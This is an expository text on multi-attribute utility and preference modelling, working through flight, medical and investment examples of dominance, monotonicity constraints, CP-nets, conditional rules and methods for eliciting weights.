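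A plan can have higher expected utility than another on every attribute and still be worse overall. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013; first published in 1997) shows this with an example in which overall utility is the product of two scores. The first plan gives an even chance of scores of 1 and 0 or of 0 and 1, so each score averages 1/2, but the product is always 0. The second plan gives each of those results a probability of 1/4, and scores of 1/3 on both attributes a probability of 1/2. Each score averages only 5/12, but the expected product is 1/18, so the second plan is better overall. Ha and Haddawy prove that a plan with higher expected utility on every attribute is better overall if the utility function is additive, or if the attributes are statistically independent within each plan.

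They assumed an additive function when they applied the idea to deep venous thrombosis, in which blood clots form in the deep veins. Their program compared 1,022 strategies for testing and treatment on four attributes: death, a clot reaching the lungs, bleeding, and cost. Comparing the strategies attribute by attribute eliminated all but 91, without any trade-offs between attributes.

The program then chose bleeding and lung clots, the pair of attributes whose rankings of the surviving strategies disagreed most. Giving them weights of 0.01 and 0.02 eliminated another 66 strategies, leaving 25. A trade-off between this pair and death reduced those to four. In simulations, choosing the first question this way eliminated on average 89 percent as many options as the best possible choice, compared with 65 percent for a random choice.

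These results depend on the additive form as well as on the directions. Ha and Haddawy (2013; first published in 1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, work with the multilinear formula instead. In a weighted sum whose scales all run from worst to best, monotonicity simply means that no weight is negative. In a multilinear formula, an interaction constant can be negative, but each attribute's total effect must still be positive. Suppose that fare, time and layover each have two levels, scored 0 for the worse and 1 for the better. A low fare is an improvement in all four combinations of the other two attributes if:

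k₁ > 0

k₁ + k₁₂ > 0

k₁ + k₁₃ > 0

k₁ + k₁₂ + k₁₃ + k₁₂₃ > 0

The other two attributes add eight more inequalities. Each comparison that the person makes adds further ones, and the system can rank any pair on which all the remaining sets of constants agree. For example, suppose a traveller says she prefers a cheap, slow flight to an expensive, fast one, with or without a layover. The system can then infer that she prefers a cheap, slow, nonstop flight to this gamble:

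- a 50 percent chance of an expensive, fast, nonstop flight
- a 30 percent chance of a cheap, slow flight with a layover
- a 20 percent chance of an expensive, fast flight with a layover

The sure flight is better than every flight she could get from the gamble. Harder cases need an algorithm. Ha and Haddawy propose one, but its running time grows quickly with the number of attributes. For eight attributes, their bound on the running time is the number of inequalities raised to the power of 127.

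### Imposing a direction on a learned model

Many systems learn their scores from records of choices or results, and they can get the direction of an attribute's effect wrong. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Mitra, a general-purpose model for tables of data, on how Londoners chose to travel. When the researchers slightly raised the cost of one mode of transport, Mitra's predicted probability of someone choosing it fell in only 50.8 percent of test cases. Yet Mitra predicted the actual choices better than a standard model whose cost effect had to be negative (74.2 percent correct against 69.8 percent). Wang and colleagues attribute this to correlation. If wealthier people take the more expensive trips, a model can learn to associate high cost with being chosen, even though nobody in the data likes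 paying more.

A developer can prevent such errors by building the direction of the effect into the model. If the formula has a single coefficient for cost, the developer need only write it as −exp(θ), which is negative for every value of θ.

A neural network needs more constraints. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes networks that learn a curve for each connection. Each number that controls a curve equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive, so the curve can only rise. Every weight is also positive, and the activation functions (the fixed functions inside the network) never fall. Adding or chaining rising functions produces another rising function, so the whole network rises too.

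*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes a softer method that penalises a travel-choice model during training for effects with the wrong sign. A penalty doesn't guarantee the right sign, so someone has to check the fitted model. Here, all eleven effects of time, fares and transfers had the expected sign in both datasets.

If the assumed direction is right, the constraint can improve accuracy by ruling out patterns that exist only by chance in the training data. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks to reproduce functions that increase in every input. With four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 for the monotone network and 105 for the unconstrained one. The test favoured the monotone network because the target functions were chosen to be monotone.

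Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the effect of monotonicity constraints using real data on loan defaults and bankruptcies, where monotone models are common. He compared constrained and unconstrained versions of boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. The constrained versions reject any split that would move the prediction in the wrong direction. His main measure, AUC, is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The average reduction in AUC from the constraints ranged from 0.1 percent on a dataset of about a million loans to 2.4 percent on one of about 10,500 Polish companies, where he constrained 41 of the 64 variables.

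Koklev also deliberately reversed the directions. For the one software library he tested this way, the average loss rose from 0.9 to 8.6 percent, and it reached 21.2 percent on one dataset. On the Polish data, the loss with reversed directions was only 1.6 times the loss with the intended ones. He says the choice of constraints may need to be reconsidered when the two losses are similar. Lenders can run this check because they eventually find out who defaulted, but a system that ranks flights may have no comparable record of what the traveller preferred.

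Models of travel choice can guarantee that a higher price never makes an option more attractive, with little loss of accuracy. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a formula that has a negative cost coefficient with predictions from models such as Mitra. On people who were not in the training data, the combination came within one percentage point of the unconstrained models' accuracy. The guarantee applies only while those models' predictions stay fixed. If they are recalculated at the new price, the combination can again treat a higher price as an advantage.

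### When the best level is in the middle

Some attributes are best at an intermediate level. Blood pressure, for example, can be too high or too low. A system that assumes lower is always better, perhaps because its developers were thinking of patients with hypertension, would rank a dangerously low reading above a healthy one. This error is hard to undo if the system also discards dominated options, meaning those it rates worse than another option on at least one attribute and better on none. It could discard the option with the healthy reading before asking about trade-offs, and the user's answers would not bring it back.

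Wellman proposes two repairs. The first is to split the range at the best level and assert that higher values are better below that level and worse above it. If the best systolic pressure for a patient is 120, the system can infer that 110 is better than 100 and that 140 is better than 160. It can't compare 100 with 140 without more information about preferences.

The second repair is to replace the reading with its distance from the ideal, so that less is always better. This lets the system compare any two readings, but only by assuming that 100 and 140 are equally bad. The distance also doesn't show whether the pressure is too high or too low, which matters for choosing a drug. The system must calculate distances before it averages. A treatment that leaves the patient at 80 half the time and 160 the other half has an average reading of 120, which looks ideal, but an average distance of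 40.

A more flexible version uses two attributes, the shortfall below the ideal and the excess above it. Less is better for both, but each has its own weight, so a shortfall of 20 can count as much as an excess of 50. Krasnov and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth function on a bounded range is the sum of an increasing function and a decreasing one.

All of these repairs require knowing the ideal value, which Wellman notes may vary with other aspects of the problem. If it depends on the patient's other illnesses, the system has to measure distance from that patient's own ideal. Sometimes it is better not to impose a direction. Koklev advises leaving age unconstrained in credit models unless there is evidence for a direction, because age often has a U-shaped relationship with risk.

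### Satiation and thresholds

More of an attribute can stop being useful without becoming harmful. Someone who uses 10 gigabytes of mobile data a month gains nothing from raising the limit from 50 to 100. Choosing the larger allowance at the same price does no harm, so dominance is still safe. But if the score rises linearly with the allowance, the extra 50 gigabytes add points that can outweigh a higher price. Capping the score at the level where the person has enough solves this, but that level differs between people and may change, for example if someone starts watching films on the train.

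A threshold has the opposite effect and can make a small change matter a great deal. Wellman's example is a mother who would give up a lot of life expectancy for a better chance of seeing her child graduate from college. Suppose the graduation is three years away and is worth as much to her as six extra years of life. One treatment gives her four years for certain, and another gives an even chance of two years or ten. A score that rises linearly with years of life ranks the second higher, by 6 to 4. With the graduation included, the first is worth 4 + 6 = 10 and the second 6 + 3 = 9.

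The direction is correct in both calculations, since she always prefers a longer life, but the straight line lacks a jump at three years. It is easier to put the jump into the function for years of life than to add "alive at the graduation" as a separate attribute, which would lead to questions about impossible cases, such as living for two years and attending. The system still has to find out about the graduation, and a standard health questionnaire won't cover it.

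### Attributes that stand in for something else

People often use price to judge quality. Someone who finds a hotel room for $40 in an area where most cost $150 may suspect something is wrong with it and choose a more expensive one. This doesn't mean she likes paying more. The list of attributes leaves out quality, so she has to judge it by price.

Designers can add quality as an attribute, so that a lower price is better among rooms of the same quality. But the system may have only star ratings or reviews, which are imperfect substitutes for quality. If it has nothing better than the price, it can estimate quality from the price and still treat paying less as better. That requires data on how price and quality are related. It also fails for buyers who want the high price itself, such as someone choosing a gift that should look expensive.

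Ranking treatments by life expectancy requires neutrality towards risk, as in the aneurysm case, and not just a preference for a longer life. An operation that kills 20 percent of patients immediately and gives the rest ten years has a life expectancy of eight years, but many people would prefer seven years for certain. Wellman discusses a common approximation, the DEALE, that avoids this problem by assuming a constant death rate. Under that assumption, a higher life expectancy means a better chance of surviving any given length of time, so anyone who prefers a longer life should also prefer a higher life expectancy. The assumption fails for surgery, where much of the risk comes at the start.

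Substitution can also reverse people's judgements even when the attribute is visible. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it contained 31 intact pieces and dominated the smaller set. People who saw only one set offered about $33 on average for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

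This is probably because people find it hard to tell whether 31 pieces is a lot without a comparison, while broken pieces make a set look poor. A developer could add the share of broken pieces as an attribute and fit the separate valuations well, but the system would then recommend the smaller set to people who would pay more for the larger one if they saw both. Here it would be better to keep the monotonicity assumption and show people both sets. In the hotel example, however, seeing both prices would only strengthen the traveller's suspicion of the cheap room, so the model needs the missing attribute.

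## Rules that change preferences with the situation

Adding a missing attribute, as in the hotel example, works if a person's preferences are stable once the description is complete. Sometimes people want different things in different situations, and a system then needs conditional rules. Each rule changes part of the preference model when a named condition holds. It can change:

- the direction of a preference, as when a longer life is better except in a permanent vegetative state
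- the preferred level of an attribute, as in the stock example, which *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) repeats, of red wine with meat and white with fish
- a weight, as when cost stops mattering because an employer is paying
- the set of allowed options, as when a company refuses to pay fares above $450

A rule that changes preferences with the situation is easier to apply when its condition is the same for every option. For example, who pays for a trip is usually settled before the traveller compares flights, so the system can score every flight with one set of weights. But a patient's future health depends on the treatment, so different treatments can fall under different rules. The system then has to compare a result under one rule with a result under another, and the rules may not contain enough information for that.

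### When a longer life is worse

Wellman's assertion that a longer life is better doesn't fit someone who would want doctors to stop life support if she were in a vegetative state. For her, he replaces it with two narrower assertions:

- utility increases with years of life if health status is not "brain-dead"
- utility decreases with years of life if health status is "brain-dead"

The second assertion means she would rather have life support stopped now than next month, and next month than never. Someone who was indifferent would need a different assertion. Wellman notes that neither assertion shows how life in one state of health compares with life in the other.

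Years of life is no longer preferentially independent of health, but it still meets a weaker condition called generalized preferential independence. The person must rank years of life in the same order, in exactly the reverse order, or as all equally good, whatever the levels of the other attributes. The condition would fail for someone who would want to live six more months with advanced dementia, to say goodbye, but not six more years.

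URP could record this condition, but none of its theorems used it. The corresponding condition for gambles, generalized utility independence, is more useful. It lets a change in health multiply the utility function for years of life by a positive number, zero, or a negative number, and URP had a theorem that derives a formula from such conditions. In quality-adjusted life years, for example, ten years at a quality of 0.8 are worth 8, but a negative multiplier of −0.14 makes ten years worth −1.4. That is worse than immediate death, which is worth 0, and each further year at −0.14 lowers the total.

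*Comparison of four value sets derived using different TTO and DCE approaches* reports the figure of −0.14 as the average score for the worst state that a seven-part health questionnaire can describe. Yet 47 of the 75 people who valued this state (62.7 percent) preferred it to death. The average is negative because the other 28 placed the state further below death than the majority placed it above. A program that used the average would therefore treat more time in this state as worse for everyone, including the majority who would want to live longer.

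Many seriously ill patients rate some states as no better than death. *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) surveyed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9 percent rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2 percent said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9 percent of needing round-the-clock care. But more than 70 percent rated living in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death, so a rule about "severe disability" would be far too broad.

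These percentages include patients who rated a state as equal to death, a rating that doesn't reverse the order. One of the researchers gives further reasons for caution in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a health economics centre at the university. The questions described one problem at a time, so patients may have given it too much importance or imagined other problems along with it. Most patients weren't living in the states they rated, and people sometimes adapt to conditions they expected to find intolerable.

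*An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* reports a survey that supports Wellman's example, though the survey did not sample patients. When thinking about adults, 53.6 percent of respondents could name a state so bad that they would choose immediate death. Most of these respondents described vegetative states or severe brain damage.

### When somebody else pays

With the weight on cost set to zero because an employer is paying, the original two flights score:

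Flight 1: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.15

Flight 2: 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.425

Flight 2 now has the higher score. Rescaling the two remaining weights to add up to 1 would double both scores without changing their order. Wellman suggests something similar for medicine, where patients may not care much about costs that their insurance covers.

This rule is cruder than it needs to be. Flight 2's advantages are worth $220 to the traveller and it costs $250 more, so she should take it whenever she pays less than 88 percent of the fare herself. Even a refund of an eighth of the fare from her employer would change the recommendation. If the system redefines the attribute as the amount the traveller pays, it can handle full and partial refunds with the original weight and no rule.

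Setting the weight on price to zero also means that a $2,000 flight beats a $200 one if it is a minute shorter, which is why employers set limits. A $450 limit removes Flight 2 and leaves Flight 1. Unlike with a large weight on price, no time saving can make up for exceeding the limit. A limit is right if the employer will refuse to pay $451, but wrong if the employer only wants people to keep costs down.

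### Preferences that depend on other choices

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) describes a way to represent preferences whose order depends on other attributes. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, needs no numbers, but it covers only choices without risk.

To build one, a system first asks which attributes affect the traveller's preference between the levels of each attribute, and it draws an arrow from each of those attributes to the one they affect. Suppose that her preference about stops depends on the time of departure, and that her preference about the type of fare depends on the stops. The graph is then a chain:

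departure → stops → fare type

The system next asks for her preference in each case that the arrows distinguish.

| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | none | morning over evening |
| Stops | morning | nonstop over one stop |
| Stops | evening | one stop over nonstop |
| Fare type | nonstop | basic over flexible |
| Fare type | one stop | flexible over basic |

Each row states a preference that applies when all other attributes are equal. Leaving out an arrow also makes an assumption. No arrow joins departure to fare type, so for a given number of stops, the traveller must rank the fare types the same way for morning and evening departures. The tables stay small only if few arrows lead to each attribute, since an attribute that depends on ten others with two levels each would need 1,024 rows.

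An improving change moves one attribute to a level ranked higher in that attribute's table and leaves the other attributes unchanged. The next table lists the improving changes for all eight flights.

| | Flight | One improving change leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | morning, nonstop, basic | none |
| B | morning, nonstop, flexible | A |
| C | morning, one stop, flexible | B |
| D | morning, one stop, basic | A or C |
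| E | evening, one stop, flexible | C |
| F | evening, one stop, basic | D or E |
| G | evening, nonstop, basic | A or F |
| H | evening, nonstop, flexible | B, E or G |

One flight is better than another if a series of improving changes leads from the second to the first. By this test, the traveller's five statements rank 27 of the 28 pairs of flights. Only D (morning, one stop, basic) and E (evening, one stop, flexible) stay unranked. Improving changes lead from each of them to A, B and C, but not from either one to the other.

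A longer search wouldn't show whether the traveller prefers flight D or flight E. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if a CP-net has no cycles and no series of improving changes leads from one outcome to another, some ranking that fits every table puts the first outcome above the second. Exactly two rankings of the eight flights fit every table, and they differ only in the order of D and E. D goes against the traveller's preferences about stops and fare type, E goes against her preference about departure, and she hasn't said which is worse.

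The tables do imply some priorities that she never mentioned. C goes against her preference about stops and E against her preference about departure, yet C must be better, because changing E's departure from evening to morning, which she prefers, turns it into C. In general, going against one preference is worse than going against a single preference that depends on it. If the traveller would choose E over C, her preference for mornings depends on the stops, and the graph is missing an arrow from stops to departure.

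### Finding the best option and comparing others

To find the best combination, the system follows the arrows and gives each attribute its preferred level, given the levels already chosen. Here it chooses morning, then nonstop, then basic. If only evening flights are available, it starts with evening, then chooses one stop and flexible. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

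This procedure suits systems that can produce any combination. Boutilier and colleagues describe a tool that displays a medical record with six parts, including scans, a graph and doctors' notes, which can appear in 432 combinations. The tool first hides the CT image, which makes a processed version of the X-ray preferable. If the doctor zooms in on one part of the CT image, the tool keeps that choice fixed and recalculates the rest, so it shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

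Airlines don't offer every combination of departure time, fare type and stops. If flight A is sold out, the system has to compare the flights that remain, and it may need a surprisingly long series of improving changes to prove that one is better than another. For example, B and G are both nonstop, and B has the better departure time but the worse fare type. To get from G to B, the system has to make the fare flexible, which is an improvement only on a flight with a stop. The shortest series therefore adds a stop, makes the fare flexible, moves the flight to the morning and removes the stop. If the system moves the flight to the morning first, it reaches A and can't continue to B, because no change improves on A.

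How hard such comparisons are depends on the graph. For attributes with two levels each, Boutilier and colleagues show that:

- if each attribute depends on at most one other, the time needed grows with the square of the number of attributes
- if attributes can depend on several others, but the graph would contain no loops even without its arrowheads, the time is still polynomial as long as the number of arrows into each attribute is limited
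- if the graph can contain such loops, the problem is NP-complete even when there is never more than one route along the arrows between two attributes, so no known method is fast in every case

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues later proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2008) that when the graph can also contain cycles, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still.

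A booking site may need only a list that contradicts none of the traveller's statements. For a graph without cycles, sorting *m* flights with *n* attributes this way takes time proportional to *n* × *m*². In the example, the quick test behind this method looks at departure first and puts every morning flight above every evening flight, so D is listed above E, although the reverse order fits the traveller's statements equally well. She can't tell from the list that D is above E because of the shape of the graph and not because of anything she said.

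### Adding importance and numbers

TCP-nets, which Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak introduced in 2002, can settle the comparison between D and E. They extend CP-nets with statements that one attribute matters more than another, either always or under some condition. D and E both have one stop, so if the traveller says that departure matters more than fare type, D is better.

Numerical penalties can also decide between D and E, but they can hide that a choice was made. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) approximates CP-nets with soft constraints, which a solution may break for a numerical penalty. This makes solutions easier to compare. Suppose a system charges penalties of 4, 2 and 1 for going against the preferences about departure, stops and fare type. D's total is then 3 and E's is 4, so D wins. With penalties of 5, 4 and 3, D's total is 7 and E's is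 5, so E wins. Both sets of penalties agree with all five of the traveller's statements. Both totals are generalized additive functions, because each penalty depends only on an attribute and the one before it in the chain.

*The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) shows how people can state such numbers directly and how to add them to a CP-net. In one example, a person choosing paint says that colour is five times as important as price. McGeachie interprets this to mean that utility rises five times as fast when colour improves as when price does. A statement can cover several attributes at once or apply only under some condition, and people can leave other trade-offs open.

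### Rules from profiles, choices and language

Few customers would fill in preference tables, so a knowledge-based recommender may use rules that set weights from the customer's profile. For example, an adviser's program might score two funds on growth and on how easily the customer can withdraw money.

| | Growth | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fund 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

For customers under 35, one rule gives growth a weight of 0.8 and access a weight of 0.2, so Fund 1 scores higher than Fund 2, 0.76 to 0.50. For customers who plan to buy a home within three years, another rule sets the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, so Fund 2 scores higher, 0.70 to 0.48. The rules require only two facts about the customer, but the weights are an expert's guess about what such customers want.

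A system can also learn from choices how preferences vary with the situation. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) models each choice as the option with the lowest total disutility, a measure of what the person wants to avoid. It uses past choices to estimate how the distribution of these disutilities depends on features of the context. If the features included who was paying, it could learn that fares matter less on business trips without anyone writing a rule. But the result is a probability distribution, which a traveller would find harder to check and correct than the sentence "ignore the fare if my employer is paying".

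Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, studied a program that tries to learn a person's CP-net by proposing a network, seeing one comparison that the network gets wrong, and trying again. They proved that the program can't learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently this way, but that it can if it also chooses comparisons to ask the person about.

People often state conditions explicitly in written requests, such as "nonstop if I leave in the morning, but one stop in the evening". The language-model system of Jovine and colleagues can't represent this condition because it turns a traveller's priorities into weights for a single sum. A language model could fill in preference tables instead, but someone would still have to check that the tables matched the stated conditions.

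### Missing and misread conditions

A rule can include one condition and omit another that matters just as much. In the choice experiment *Does context matter?*, people compared health states with death, either with no further information or in a scenario of palliative care with three months to live and limited support. The scenario raised the share of health states valued as worse than death from 15.5 to 32.5 percent in Australia, from 5.3 to 14.7 percent in Ireland, and from 12.2 to 24.6 percent in the UK. A rule based only on the health state would treat both situations alike.

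The condition that a preference depends on may be missing from the data. SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) describes interviews with 29 older adults who had serious illnesses. The most common features of the states they considered equal to or worse than death were being a burden on loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections, neither of which appears in a record of diagnoses and physical function.

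A program can misread a condition even when it is in the data. Wellman labels his exception "brain-dead", but his example is a vegetative state, a different diagnosis. A program that looked for a diagnosis of brain death would never apply the rule to the patients it was meant for. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* warns against a misreading with more serious consequences, which is to assume that people who call such a state worse than death mean that they would want doctors to withdraw treatment.

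A system that is unsure whether a condition holds can use a probability instead of a yes or no. For the two original flights, if there is more than a 12 percent chance that the traveller's employer will pay, she expects to pay less than $220 of the extra $250, so Flight 2 is the better choice (assuming she is neutral towards risk over such amounts). In a health decision, a condition may have to be much more likely before it changes the choice. Suppose a patient's next ten years will have a quality of either 0.8 or −0.14. By the earlier figures, prolonging life gains 8 in the first case and loses 1.4 in the second, so it has the higher expected value unless the chance of the worse state is above 85 percent.

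### Comparisons that are not all else equal

Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that it would be better than a square table of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. Nunes and colleagues point out that some systems use the broader reading and apply a preference in any context. If someone says she prefers a low price, such a system ranks every cheaper car above every more expensive one.

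The broader reading produces a contradiction when applied to the eight flights. The traveller prefers morning to evening, so D must be better than E. But she also prefers a flexible fare to a basic one if there is a stop, so E must be better than D. Her statements are consistent, and the conflict arises only because the system applies each one to flights that differ in other ways.

### Cycles

People can also contradict themselves under the all-else-equal reading. Suppose a traveller makes four statements on different occasions:

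- in the morning, she prefers nonstop to one stop
- with one stop, she prefers morning to evening
- in the evening, she prefers one stop to nonstop
- on a nonstop flight, she prefers evening to morning

Rules that change preferences with the situation can create a cycle, so that no single ranking fits them all. For example, a person's rules could make a nonstop morning flight better than a one-stop morning flight, the one-stop morning flight better than a one-stop evening flight, the one-stop evening flight better than a nonstop evening flight, and the nonstop evening flight better than the nonstop morning flight.

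Indifference can cause the same problem. A traveller may say that she doesn't mind when she leaves, but that she prefers a nonstop flight in the morning and a one-stop flight in the evening. She probably means that a nonstop morning flight and a one-stop evening flight are equally good. Under the all-else-equal reading, she is indifferent between morning and evening when both flights are nonstop, and when both have one stop. Combined with her other preferences, this again makes the nonstop morning flight better than itself.

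In both cases, the system can treat departure and stops as one attribute with four levels and ask her to rank the levels. This becomes less practical as the system combines more attributes. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples with cycles, except in areas such as page layout, where the best way to show each part depends on the parts next to it.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

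If the general rule that longer life is better covers every state of health, it contradicts the rule for vegetative states. Wellman avoids the contradiction by restricting the general rule, but he would have to rewrite it for each new exception. A default mechanism leaves the general rule unchanged and gives priority to a more specific rule wherever both apply. McGeachie includes a simple default system for trade-offs and outlines how one could use more general theories of default reasoning.

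Giving priority to the more specific rule doesn't settle every conflict. Both of the adviser's rules apply to a 30-year-old who is about to buy a home, and neither is more specific, since some home buyers are 35 or older and some people under 35 aren't buying a home. The program could give priority to the rule about the home, which would rank Fund 2 first. It could also average the two rules' weights, giving growth 0.6 and access 0.4, which would rank Fund 1 first by 0.62 to 0.60.

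Wellman planned a more cautious approach for properties such as risk aversion. URP would list the factors for and against a property and accept the property only if no factor counted against it. For the two funds, the equivalent would be to set no weights until the customer said how much growth she would give up to have her money available for the house.

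## Setting the weights, and why they cannot be reused freely

A weight is meaningful only as part of a rate of exchange, such as how much growth the customer would give up for access to her money. In the flight example, the weight of 0.5 on cost applies to the step from $600 to $200. It doesn't mean that cost makes up half of what the traveller cares about. If every flight cost between $300 and $310, money would matter to her as much as ever, but a cost scale covering only those $10 should have almost no weight, because at $30 an hour she would pay the full $10 to save 20 minutes.

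In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) distinguishes two meanings of "weight". An importance weight expresses how much an attribute matters compared with the others. A swing weight expresses how much an attribute's change from its worst to its best level matters compared with the worst-to-best changes in the others. A weighted sum of scores from 0 to 1 needs swing weights.

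### Swing weights

To elicit swing weights, an analyst asks the person to imagine an option with the worst listed level of every attribute, which for the flights means $600, 12 hours and a layover. The person then chooses the attribute they would most like to move to its best level. The first traveller chooses the fare, and that swing gets 100 points. She rates the other swings against it, giving 60 points to cutting the journey from 12 hours to 4 and 40 points to avoiding the layover. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for fare, 0.3 for journey time and 0.2 for avoiding a layover.

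The method assumes she can judge how much better one improvement is than another, not only which is better. It also requires difference independence, which Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) list among the assumptions of the additive formula in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. Difference independence means that the size of an improvement on one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The second traveller, who cares more about saving an hour when the flight is nonstop, doesn't meet this condition.

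### Trade-off questions

Trade-off questions ask only for indifference between two options. The analyst offers a 4-hour flight with a layover at $600, and a 12-hour flight with a layover at a fare that he lowers from $600 until the traveller doesn't mind which she takes. She values eight hours at $240, so he stops at $360, which scores 0.6 on the cost scale. Everything else in the two totals cancels, which leaves:

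weight on time = 0.6 × weight on cost

A second comparison, between a nonstop flight at $600 and a flight with a layover at $440, gives the layover 0.4 times the weight on cost. The weights must add up to 1, so the weight on cost is 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. The calculation uses the score of a $360 fare, so the analyst must know the shape of the cost function before working out any weights.

The answers may also depend on where the adjustment starts. Sun and colleagues expected people to stop too close to the starting point, an error known as anchoring. A traveller whose considered answers are $360 and $440 might stop at $400 and $480, which would raise the weight on cost to 0.56. The analyst can also ask in the other direction, improving the fare or the journey time from its worst level until the change is worth as much as avoiding the layover. Stopping too soon then distorts the weights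 differently, and travel time, the middle attribute, gets more weight than in the first version.

The best–worst trade-off method asks both sets of questions and chooses the weights that minimize the largest disagreement with any answer. Sun and colleagues compared the procedures with 336 people, who each answered questions about apartments with three attributes. They report that anchoring significantly affected the weights and that the combined method reduced this effect. This is evidence that the two sets of questions produce different weights and that combining them reduces the problem, but not that the combined weights are correct, because the participants' true weights are unknown.

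### Standard gambles

For choices that involve risk, the weights are the constants in the utility function, and the analyst finds them with gambles. To find the constant for cost, he asks the traveller to choose between a flight with the best fare and the worst of everything else ($200, 12 hours, a layover) and a gamble with probability *p* of the flight that is best on all three attributes and 1 − *p* of the flight that is worst on all three. The constant is the value of *p* that makes her indifferent, because the best flight has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. Two more gambles give the constants for time and layover.

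The analyst scales swing weights and trade-off weights to add up to 1. Constants from gambles don't have to add up to 1, and Keeney uses their sum to choose the formula for the utility function. Constants of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1, so the function is additive. Constants of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 add up to 0.8, so the function is multiplicative with a positive *k* of about 0.94, and improvements on different attributes reinforce each other. If the sum is above 1, *k* is negative and improvements partly substitute for each other.

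This test works only if one of the two formulas fits. With three or more attributes, one of the formulas will fit if one attribute is utility independent of all the others and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The test also requires the person to think clearly about probabilities and rank gambles by expected utility.

One way to test the resulting function is to compare it with choices that were not used to build it. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem examined how safe twenty US Air Force pilots thought it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. They used the multilinear formula to build a utility function for each pilot, then compared its rankings with the pilot's own choices in forty pairs of situations. They judged the results satisfactory.

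### Pairwise ratio judgments

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a person states how many times as important one attribute is as another. On the scale given in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026), 1 means equal importance, 3 weak, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme, with the even numbers in between. Suppose a traveller says that cost is twice as important as time and three times as important as the layover, and that time is twice as important as the layover.

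| | Cost | Time | Layover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Layover | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing each number by its column total and averaging along each row gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent, because two of them, each a ratio of two, imply that the third should be four, and she said three. To measure this, a program multiplies the table by the weights, divides each result by the weight for its row, and averages the results. Consistent answers would give 3, the number of attributes, and hers give 3.009. The program subtracts 3, divides by 2 (one less than the number of attributes), and divides again by 0.58, a benchmark for random answers about three attributes. The result, called the consistency ratio, is about 0.008, well below the usual limit of 0.1.

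Some inconsistency comes from the scale. In a table from Han and colleagues, law students rated one criterion 5 times as important as a second, and the second 5 times as important as a third. To be consistent, they would have had to rate the first 25 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9. They answered 7, which gives a consistency ratio of about 0.16.

A more serious problem for the flight formula is that the question doesn't mention a range. The traveller can say that cost is twice as important as time without knowing whether fares go up to $600 or $1,000. The weights of 0.54 and 0.30 imply that an hour is worth about $28 if fares go up to $600, and about $55 if they go up to $1,000. Her consistency ratio is the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues also note that AHP weights represent each attribute's contribution to an option's overall value, not a rate of compensation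 between attributes. A developer who wants to use them in a weighted sum should convert them into dollars per hour and ask the traveller whether the figure is right.

### Widening a scale and keeping the weights

Suppose a search also returns a $1,000 flight, which the traveller would never book, and the program stretches its cost scale to include it. The scale now runs from $200 to $1,000, but the weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flight 1's fare scores 0.9375 and Flight 2's scores 0.625.

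Flight 1: 0.5 × 0.9375 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.619

Flight 2: 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.738

The program now recommends Flight 2, although neither the flights nor the traveller changed. Half a point used to cover $400 and now covers $800, so each dollar counts half as much. In the model, an hour is now worth $60 and a nonstop flight $320, twice what she would pay for each.

When the functions are linear, the correction is to multiply each weight by its attribute's new range divided by the old one, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The weight on cost doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the others stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing all three by their sum, 1.5, gives 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133.

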